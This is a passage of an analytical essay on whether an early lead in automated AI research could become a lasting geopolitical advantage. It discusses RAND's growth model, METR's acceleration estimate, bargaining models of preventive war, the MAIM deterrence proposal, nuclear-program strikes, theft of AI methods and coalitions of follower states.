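| τ | How strongly a lack of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

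Once the head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful and copying closes the quality gap, the lead keeps growing when

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop between quality and use, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. If β and ρ are both 0.2, λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.2, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.03, so the lead grows. If followers copy twice as fast, λx becomes −0.30 and the right side rises to 0.06, so the lead shrinks.

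The next table shows the size of the effect if Δx and Δz both start at 0.5, investment responds immediately and both blocs pay the same for capital. At the start, the leader's AI is about 1.65 times as good as the follower's and 1.65 times as widely used, so the leader's income per person is 2.7 times the follower's.

| Years | Leader's income relative to the follower's, λx = −0.15 | The same, with copying twice as fast |
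|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 3.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 20 | 5.4 times | 1.5 times |

In the model, doubling the speed of copying turns a widening gap into a narrowing one, but either change takes decades. A lead can therefore reinforce itself and still leave the follower plenty of time to respond.

Even the faster rate of copying looks slow for AI. With λx at −0.30, copying alone would halve the quality gap every 2.3 years, whereas DeepSeek matched o1 in 130 days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because matching one model is easier than closing a gap across a whole economy, and OpenAI had a better model by then. But if copying halved the gap every six months, the lead would grow only if β and ρ both exceeded about 0.53. None of RAND's simulations include copying that fast. Sytsma based the −0.30 limit on studies of how quickly companies' research loses its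 value, which may be a poor guide to software that developers publish or rivals distill.

A hardware shortage doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the leader can spend its higher income on more chips, which let it use more AI and learn more from that use. When hardware limits both blocs, the lead grows if βμ > λx(λh + μ). With β at 0.2, λx at −0.15 and λh at −0.2, it grows when μ is 0.1 but shrinks when μ is 0.05. Sytsma compares a μ of 0.1 to a wartime mobilization that puts about 10% of national output into AI hardware. On these numbers, a state could build a growing lead through chips only by spending so much that its rivals would notice.

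### What RAND's simulations found

RAND ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half of them. That share ranged from 38.8%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62.0%, with a two-year head start and fast investment. In about a fifth of the runs, the gap closed. In the rest, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower.

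These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λx, so they are not probabilities that one country will dominate. Five eighths of that range is positive, and in this model the lead grows whenever λx is positive, regardless of the other values. So about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had self-reinforcing AI research from the beginning. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 were in this group. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs, about one in twenty, reached that gap, because copying closes the quality gap in those runs.

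The top of the range, 0.50, rests on several guesses. Sytsma starts with software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and assumes that automated research makes this growth four times as fast. He also assumes that half of the improvement matters for the economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after others copy it. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53.

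The problem with using this number as λx is that it measures how fast the gap would grow, whereas λx is the growth per unit of existing gap. A constant fourfold speed-up, like A's, adds the same amount to the gap every month, so it belongs in φ, the head start. It would make λx positive only if getting further ahead made A faster still. The simulations therefore show what follows if AI research reinforces itself, but give little reason to think that it will.

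RAND also tested two packages of measures that a follower could use after the leader had become five times as rich. The stronger package limited the leader's advanced chips and restricted its supply chains and its ability to build more hardware. The weaker one restricted where the leader could sell and use its AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each package prevented a hundredfold gap.

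| Package | Strength | AI research reinforces itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and supply chains | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Limits on where the leader's AI is used | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helps when AI research reinforces itself. Under those conditions, strong limits on chips and supply chains prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, more than twice as often as when it waited until the gap was fivefold. Late action does so little because the limits leave most of the feedback loop intact. At medium strength they lower λx by only 0.04, for example from 0.30 to 0.26, so the lead still reinforces itself. Even strong limits delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average.

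Sytsma concludes that the timing of a follower's limits on the leader may matter more than their strength. This fits the case of self-reinforcing research better than the others. In those other cases, strong limits worked more than 90% of the time even at a fivefold gap, while weak ones worked only 30% of the time. Those percentages come from only about 80 runs. The model also assumes that the leader does not retaliate and that the follower has something to withhold, which may not be true of a follower that makes no chips or chip-making equipment.

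The model keeps all of its effects constant for 20 years, which is hard to believe in a period of rapid change. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, a gap that would otherwise grow endlessly would be very large but finite. The model also leaves out alliances, war and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI.

### How much acceleration there has been

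The best public estimate of a speed-up inside an AI company comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

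The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

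METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't properly check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers, so it evidently believes it has secrets worth keeping.

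Each month, a company working at twice the old pace gains one month on a rival that has not sped up, so it gains 12 months in a year, compared with 36 for A. It would gain less than four months a year at the low end of METR's range and 24 at the high end.

The measured gaps suggest that rivals have sped up too. If a follower had been three months behind in late 2025 and kept to the old pace for a year while the leader doubled its speed, it would now be seven and a half months behind. If the leader had sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead, the gap would be about five and a half months. Yet the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed model in early December 2026. The true gap may be larger, since METR's estimate of the speed-up includes unreleased models and public comparisons do not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,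 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models reached China within months. Much of the recent acceleration therefore looks more like Kokotajlo's wind, which speeds up all the competitors, than like a private discovery. A shared acceleration shortens the leader's lead, measured in time.

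A's factor of four would be a much larger change than anything METR observed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers' work must speed up by far more than overall progress. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays the same, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

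Cotra estimates that researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast, a range that allows for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. On the same assumptions, quadrupling overall progress would require researchers to work roughly 30 to 50 times as fast, even before the easy ideas run out. To sustain that fourfold rate, A would also need its AI to keep getting better at research, or progress would slow again.

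None of this settles whether λx is positive. A company that doubles its speed once and stays at that speed gains the same distance every month, whereas self-reinforcing research would make its gain grow each month. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. If rivals' AI is only a few months behind, it speeds up their research too.

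To act early, followers would also have to recognize the acceleration early. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with access to the company's internal data, METR published that judgment almost four months later, on November 5. In that time, A's lead over B would have grown from nothing to nearly a year.

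## Why followers might attack, and why they might not

If A's lead over B grows by three months every month, B will never be in a better position to fight than it is today. B might therefore consider a preventive attack to stop A from growing stronger, even though A has no attack under way. But a war would hurt B too, perhaps terribly, so the two states ought to be able to find terms that both prefer to war.

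In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examines why states sometimes fail to do this. He starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1, B would win a war with probability 0.4, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever won. B expects 0.3 from a war and A expects 0.5, so both would prefer any deal that gives B between 0.3 and 0.5 and A the rest.

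Governments can miss such a deal because they hide or exaggerate their strength. Fearon notes that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' estimate without revealing how it planned to fight.

A deal can also fail when both sides have full information, because one side cannot credibly promise to keep its word once it is stronger. This is called a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's work to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), treats this as the more serious of the two dangers.

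### A promise A cannot make

Suppose now that A and B divide a new prize of 1 in each of T periods. B's chance of winning a war is 0.4 in the first period and 0.1 afterwards, because A's discovery will have made A much stronger. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize in every remaining period, and the war costs B 0.1 once. If B fights now, it can expect

0.4T − 0.1

If B waits, the most A can give it in the first period is the whole prize, 1. After that, A has no reason to give B more than B could get by fighting at its new, worse odds. Waiting is therefore worth at most

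1 + 0.1(T − 1) − 0.1

| Periods (T) | What B expects from fighting now | What B can count on after the first period | What A must pay B in the first period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Peace |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Peace, barely |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | War |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 | War |

A can secure peace by giving up 0.7 if there are two periods, but with four it would have to give up 1.3 at once, which is more than the 1 available.

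A fair bargain exists at T = 4. If B got 0.4 in every period, it would receive 1.6 in total, compared with the 1.5 it expects from war. A would get 2.4 instead of 2.3, assuming that war also reduces A's payoff by 0.1. But after the first period, A can keep B from fighting by giving it a total of 0.2 over the remaining three periods, instead of the 1.2 the bargain requires. B expects A to do this, so it attacks while its odds of winning are still 0.4.

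Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism can explain coups and civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would together lose by fighting. With four periods, A could secure 2.3 by fighting now and 2.6 by fighting in the next period. That shift of 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 that the two sides would together lose in a war.

### What each assumption does

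T is how long the winner's gains last. T is small in a contest over next year's export contracts, but it would be very large if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage that lasted indefinitely. The next table keeps T at 4 and changes the other assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.2 | War |
| B's chance falls only to 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Peace |
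| B's chance falls to 0.1 in three equal steps | 1.5 | 1.8 | Peace |
| War costs B 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| War costs B 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |
| There is a 50% chance that the discovery changes nothing | 1.5 | 1.65 | Peace |

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If B's chance falls to 0.1 in three steps, A can give B 0.7, then 0.5, then 0.3, and B never has a reason to attack. The states would have time to arrange such a series of concessions in a three-year takeoff, but not in a three-week one.

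Raising B's cost of war has little effect at first. A higher cost makes attacking now less attractive, but it also weakens B's threat to fight later, so A can then offer B less. In this example, B prefers peace only once the cost reaches 0.6.

That result depends on A keeping everything that peace saves. Powell works through a version in which the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings, and war destroys a fraction d of everything from then on. If the future is long and both sides are patient, the declining state fights when

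Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. For B, Δ is 0.3, so B fights only if war would destroy less than about 23% of the total. A nuclear war would probably destroy far more.

A could promise restraint, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such a promise becomes less credible as power shifts toward A. A government can create a penalty for breaking its word, for example by making the promise publicly so that breaking it would damage its reputation. But the penalty would have to outweigh the gains from dominating everyone else, and a fine that looks serious today could be trivial to a state whose economy AI had transformed. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival. The people in charge may also change, or want different things once domination is within reach.

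Patell and Guest are more hopeful when B is uncertain. B may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that A will get one, or that A would use it to threaten B's survival. In the example, B attacks only if it thinks the discovery has more than a two-thirds chance of shifting the odds as it fears. A could therefore prevent an attack by bringing B's estimate below two thirds, without fully convincing B that it was safe.

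Uncertainty can also lead a state to attack over a threat that doesn't exist. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, introduces the work of the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They point out that large, sudden shifts in power usually come from a state's own decision to arm. If rivals could see that decision clearly, their threat to attack would usually deter it. When they can't, they may attack a state that isn't arming, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. A follower might likewise bomb A because it wrongly believed that A had found a decisive method.

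### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that followers' urge to attack could be made a source of stability. They called their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. Under MAIM, each state can disrupt any rival AI project that threatens to dominate it, and all the states know this.

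The followers' options escalate, beginning with espionage to find out what the leader is doing and where. The followers can then secretly sabotage the leader's work, for instance by getting an insider or a hacker to corrupt a training run so that the model comes out worse than it should. If that fails, they can openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's power supply or cooling, and after that they can bomb the data center. The three authors thought bombing would probably be unnecessary. A further escalation would be wider hostilities that have nothing to do with AI.

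The threat is meant to deter A by convincing it that a bid for dominance would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that this differs from nuclear deterrence, which depends on punishing an attacker afterwards. MAIM would work even if A never learned who had ruined its training run. If A expects to lose the project, it may prefer to slow down and negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss in advance what would provoke each step, let rivals inspect some of their work, and avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

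They think frontier AI is easy to disrupt today. It depends on hardware worth billions of dollars in data centers that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

### Where the threat could fail

AI improves through many small steps, none as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask which of those steps would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI research carried out entirely by AI is a usable red line. That line would be hard to locate in practice, because the shift from assisted to autonomous research may be gradual. Even METR, with an inside view of Anthropic, reached a judgment on the company's early warning threshold only months after the fact.

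Hendrycks and Khoja say that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a rival may have several reasons to leave the grid alone and gives up little by doing so, whereas A, by respecting a red line, would give up research that it wants to do every day.

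*Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper by David Abecassis, argues that stable deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and that MAIM falls short. Abecassis also warned that self-improving AI could become overwhelming within days or weeks, before rivals had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. If they are right, B has time to respond, but A's lead keeps growing while B decides.

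Followers also have to see what A is doing. Wildeford and Delaney think that a state could hide a project by building it underground or spreading it over many sites, and that outsiders might misjudge a model's military value even if they knew it existed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will be able to track technical developments inside American projects, but adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies might therefore report accurately on an American breakthrough while their leaders failed to see why it mattered.

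Even a follower that knows where the data centers are may not be able to destroy enough of them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that dispersing and fortifying data centers would take time and money away from research and would warn rivals of A's intentions. That may be true, but a warning is of limited use to a follower that can no longer act on it.

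A's discovery is also hard to destroy because it is software. Even if a follower bombed A's machines, the method would survive if one copy or a few researchers did. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to compute. B would then have to destroy three quarters of A's compute just to bring A back to the followers' pace. If speed rises only with the square root of compute, B would have to destroy about 94%. If A's remaining compute then grew 3.3-fold a year, as world capacity has been growing, A would recover its lost compute in 14 months in the first case and 28 in the second. In that time, B could catch up somewhat, or A could plan retaliation.

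Wildeford and Delaney consider that revenge the biggest problem. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if the United States expects that, it can ignore China's threat to attack. The point about not needing to identify the attacker works well when a training run turns out badly for no clear reason, but a state that fires missiles at a data center would have little protection from revenge.

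Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, is that A might as well keep going if it will lose its project whether it gives in or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats still force A to spend money on defense and steer it toward less alarming research. They also argue that instability would exist without their proposal, because rivals would still want to sabotage a bid for dominance.

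That last argument is persuasive as a prediction about followers. Espionage and secret sabotage take fewer resources and carry less risk than war, and intelligence agencies already do both. MAIM is less convincing as a way to stop A, because it relies on A's project staying visible, fragile and concentrated, and the threat gives A reasons to hide, harden and disperse it.

### Whether racing invites war

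*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing also gives rivals a reason to attack. People who want the United States to build superintelligence first often say that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Against a nuclear power, that advantage would have to include some way of preventing nuclear retaliation. A nuclear-armed rival that accepts this reasoning must see an American project as a threat to its survival, and may decide that attacking is safer than waiting. It might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones.

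Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of such a war. Rivals might not realize what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, which requires a close race with no time to spare for safety.

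Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also oppose racing, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) they give several reasons to doubt that followers would attack. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experience of it. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's program. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

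These doubts suggest a fourth possibility that Katzke and Futerman's list leaves out. A follower may fully understand what superintelligence would mean, know that A is close, and expect to lose, yet still have no attack that would work without unacceptable consequences. This seems the most likely situation for most followers if A has nuclear weapons.

The belief that superintelligence is science fiction is a weaker safeguard, and it is probably getting weaker. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though a slogan isn't evidence that a government expects a weapon that defeats nuclear deterrence. They also recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a state might do so again rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if it could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which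 makes many advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that states have an incentive for preventive war as soon as they think AGI brings a decisive advantage, whether or not it does. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that affect the danger. Patell and Guest place related RAND work at the low end of published opinion about how likely preventive war is, and Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high end. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, concludes from the RAND research in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become may itself make war more likely, although he thinks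 keeping them in the dark sounds crazy.

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to expect restraint, provided they still work. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. Fearon, whose model explains why B might attack, is skeptical. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argued in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, B's prospects wouldn't fall nearly as far as 0.1. If they fell only to 0.3, peace in the simple example would hold for up to seven periods instead of three.

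### What states did about nuclear programs

The leading state can also have a reason for preventive war. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb. The same incentive appears in the four-period example if A's advantage lasts only for the second period, after which B's odds return to 0.4. In the second period A can expect 2.6 from fighting and at most 2.3 from waiting, so it attacks. Knowing that its weakness will be temporary therefore reassures B only if B trusts A not to attack during that period.

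The United States had such an opportunity from 1945 to 1949 but did not take it, partly because of moral objections and partly because an attack would have been risky. It had only about 13 bombs in the middle of 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last years longer than it did. The Soviet Union, as the follower, had no practical way to destroy the American plants, but it did have excellent spies.

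China's program came closer to provoking an attack. In July 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping it, possibly by force, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that letting China test a bomb was better than an unprovoked strike, and China tested one the following month. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that bombing would only delay the program. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites. The Americans discouraged the idea, and no strike followed.

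Israel and the United States have attacked programs in countries that did not yet have the bomb.

| Target | Attack | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Osirak reactor | Israeli air strike, June 1981 | Iraq started a larger, secret program to enrich uranium |
| Iraq's nuclear sites | American-led bombing in the 1991 Gulf War | Inspectors then found important parts of the program that the bombers had missed |
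| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar | Israeli air strike, September 2007 | Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt it |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010 | Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges but went on to enrich more uranium |
| Iran's main nuclear sites | Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | Early American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to two years |

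The clearest success is Syria, which had a single reactor, built secretly with North Korean help, that it couldn't easily replace. Iran had thousands of trained people, several sites, and one enrichment plant inside a mountain. A large AI program would look more like Iran's, with many data centers and know-how spread among its staff. Iran also carried on despite Stuxnet, which is evidence against the idea that sabotage deters.

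The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked a nuclear program or seriously considered doing so. They found that this was more likely when the two states had fought before, when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies were very different. Technical progress alone therefore did not reliably predict which programs were attacked. They later found that bombing had delayed some programs, but only under limited conditions, and that attackers often failed to destroy the most important facilities.

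Most of the attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons, and most hit states without nuclear weapons. An exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's Dimona reactor even though Israel was widely believed to have the bomb. But Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition, which Israel had not joined, and the missiles missed. On this record, a nuclear-armed A would probably face sabotage rather than bombing. An A without nuclear weapons, and with an old enemy among the followers, would be at greater risk of attack.

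The danger may be greater than the record suggests. A new nuclear state gains the power to deter its rivals, and they can usually live with that, as the United States lived with China's bomb. If A gained a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals would lose the ability to resist. A's project would also advance in months, while a nuclear program takes years, so followers would have less time to find an alternative to attacking.

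### How theft changes the sum

Theft is one such way out. Go back to four periods, and suppose B has a chance s of stealing A's method in time to keep its odds at 0.4. If the theft succeeds, B can count on 1.1 in the last three periods. If it fails, B can count on 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 1.1s + 0.2(1 − s) = 1.2 + 0.9s

Fighting now is still worth 1.5, so B waits if its chance of stealing the method is at least one third.

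| B's chance of stealing the method | What B expects after the first period | What A must pay B in the first period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 0.4 | Peace |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.85 | Peace |
| 20% | 0.38 | 1.12 | War |
| 0% | 0.2 | 1.3 | War |

If A improves its security and cuts B's chance of theft from 50% to 20%, the result is war instead of peace. In this example, the improvement leaves A worse off, because A gets 2.5 in peace and 2.3 in war. A gets the same 2.5 in peace whatever the chance of theft, because B has to receive 1.5 in total. A higher chance of theft only lets A give B less at the beginning.

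Katzke and Futerman describe the same dilemma for the United States. If rivals can steal from its project, they may keep up with it, and if they can't, they may attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, which might prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its best models. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay called the theft of weights a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Secret sabotage that reliably slowed A down would affect B's decision about whether to attack in much the same way as theft.

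Spying may have made the Soviet Union more patient after 1945, but we can't easily tell, because it couldn't have attacked the American program anyway. The argument for tolerating theft applies only where the follower could believably attack. If B would never risk war with a nuclear-armed A, better security simply helps A keep its lead.

Theft also has to be useful to the thief. If B lacks the compute to use the method properly, so that stealing it restores B's odds only to 0.25, B needs a two-thirds chance of stealing it before it prefers to wait. A state that can't use the method at all gets no reassurance from A's poor security. If the theft takes a long time, A has a period of superiority that it knows will end, which gives A von Neumann's reason to strike first.

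A would need to guard its method even if doing so made an attack more likely, because criminals, or a follower with worse intentions than B, could steal an unguarded method as easily as B could. But how A protects the method affects the risk of attack. Katzke and Futerman note that extreme security tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. Tightening security suddenly after the discovery would be especially dangerous, because B would learn that something important had happened just as it lost its easiest way to catch up.

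## What changes with ten states instead of two

Each extra follower is another state that might steal A's method. Suppose each has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year. If B were the only follower, A would have a 90% chance of keeping its secret for the year. With nine followers acting independently, that chance falls to 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 61%.

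The attempts wouldn't be independent, because all nine followers face the same defenses. One flaw in a supplier's software could let in several of them. Suppose A has a serious flaw in one year out of five, and each follower then has a 50% chance of exploiting it, but no chance in other years. Each follower still succeeds in 10% of years, and the chance of any theft in a given year is only about 20%, but in a year with the flaw, four or five followers get the method on average. One attempt can also hinder another, since a clumsy spy may prompt A to tighten security before a better one arrives.

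The outcome then depends on the thief. Suppose J, which began twelve months behind, steals the method after four months and can use it at once. If J keeps it secret, J gains three months per month on every other follower and overtakes B within four months. If J publishes it, J stays last and, working at A's speed, remains six months behind A. A trailing state with enough compute therefore has a good reason to keep the method secret, while one without compute would do better to trade it for chips or protection. Selling the method to a single buyer is difficult because the buyer can resell it. A thief that fears A more than it hopes to win might give the method to everyone.

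This complicates the earlier argument that B may hold back from attacking if it has a good chance of stealing the method. A theft by J reassures B only if J shares the method, because otherwise B has two states to fear.

### Waiting for somebody else to act

Stopping A would benefit all nine followers, but whichever one does it bears the losses and A's retaliation. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analyzed this kind of problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each follower gains b if anyone stops A, and a follower that acts loses c, which is less than b. A lone follower would act, but when there are n followers, each would rather another did it.

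If the followers are alike and can't coordinate, each acts with some probability. Let q be the probability that a follower does nothing. Acting gives it b − c for certain. Waiting gives it b unless all the others wait too, which is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. A follower is willing to leave the matter to chance only if the two are equal, so

qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

and the chance that nobody acts is

qⁿ = (c/b)ⁿ⁄⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

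The table uses a cost equal to half the benefit.

| Followers | Chance that a particular follower acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 9 | 8% | 46% |

So A is more likely to go unopposed with nine followers than with two. That is good if opposing A means bombing its data centers, and bad if it means leading a risky diplomatic effort to make A accept inspections. The result assumes that any follower could stop A alone, which overstates what most of them could do.

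Unequal strength can remove the dilemma. If B is the only follower that could survive A's retaliation, and the others would lose more than they gained by acting, they will all wait. B knows this, so it acts as if it were alone. When several states are strong enough to act, they can still end up waiting for each other, although in Diekmann's later experiments the player with the most to gain, or the least to lose, usually acted.

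An alliance reduces the number of decision-makers and changes what each one counts as a benefit. If the nine followers form three blocs of three, and each bloc cares about all its members, the loss from acting falls from a half to a sixth of the benefit, and the chance that nobody acts drops from 46% to 7%. An alliance can also do things that no member would do alone. If the loss from stopping A is three times what any one follower would gain, four allies could split the loss equally and each come out ahead, provided they trusted one another to do their share.

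### Whether the second to the tenth would combine

Kokotajlo's essay on soft takeoff was partly a reply to people who expected coalitions to offset any front-runner's technology. He thought pooling AI research would be harder than organizing a trade embargo, because he believed AI progress came from rare, talented people talking face to face. Christiano instead expected a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, in which companies sell each other what they develop, and saw no reason why it should be hard to form or why a few people would control it.

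Kokotajlo replied that such a coalition would add to the leader's hoard. To prevent that, the others would need a nearly universal embargo, and states powerful enough to enforce one could probably shut the leader down. Christiano asked why spying should work in only one direction. If the leader can't steal, he argued, it has to pay for other people's technology like anyone else. Kokotajlo answered that one project can keep a secret more easily than a large part of the world can, since somebody in a large group will leak or sell it.

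Nine followers that pool their discoveries could still fall behind A if they leak too many of them. As a rough calculation, suppose each follower makes ten useful discoveries a month and A, working four times as fast, makes 40. Without leaks in either direction, the coalition has 90 to A's 40. If each member independently leaks 5% of the shared discoveries to A, A learns 37% of them and has about 73 in all, still fewer than the coalition. If each leaks 10%, A learns 61% and has about 95, and the coalition would be behind even though it does more than twice as much research.

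Kokotajlo also pointed out that the second to tenth most powerful countries could already defeat the most powerful one if they joined forces, but that they don't normally try. He expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength.

Historical research gives him some support. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt studied the Middle East and found that states usually ally against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. Weak states are more tempted to join the threatening side, especially if no one else will protect them. Jack Levy and William Thompson (2010) found that, over five centuries, great powers often formed coalitions against the leading land power in Europe but allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. They argue that sea powers wanted access to markets more than their neighbors' territory.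 By that logic, A might attract allies if it sells its services and leaves its neighbors alone, as long as other states don't believe it is on the way to a decisive strategic advantage.

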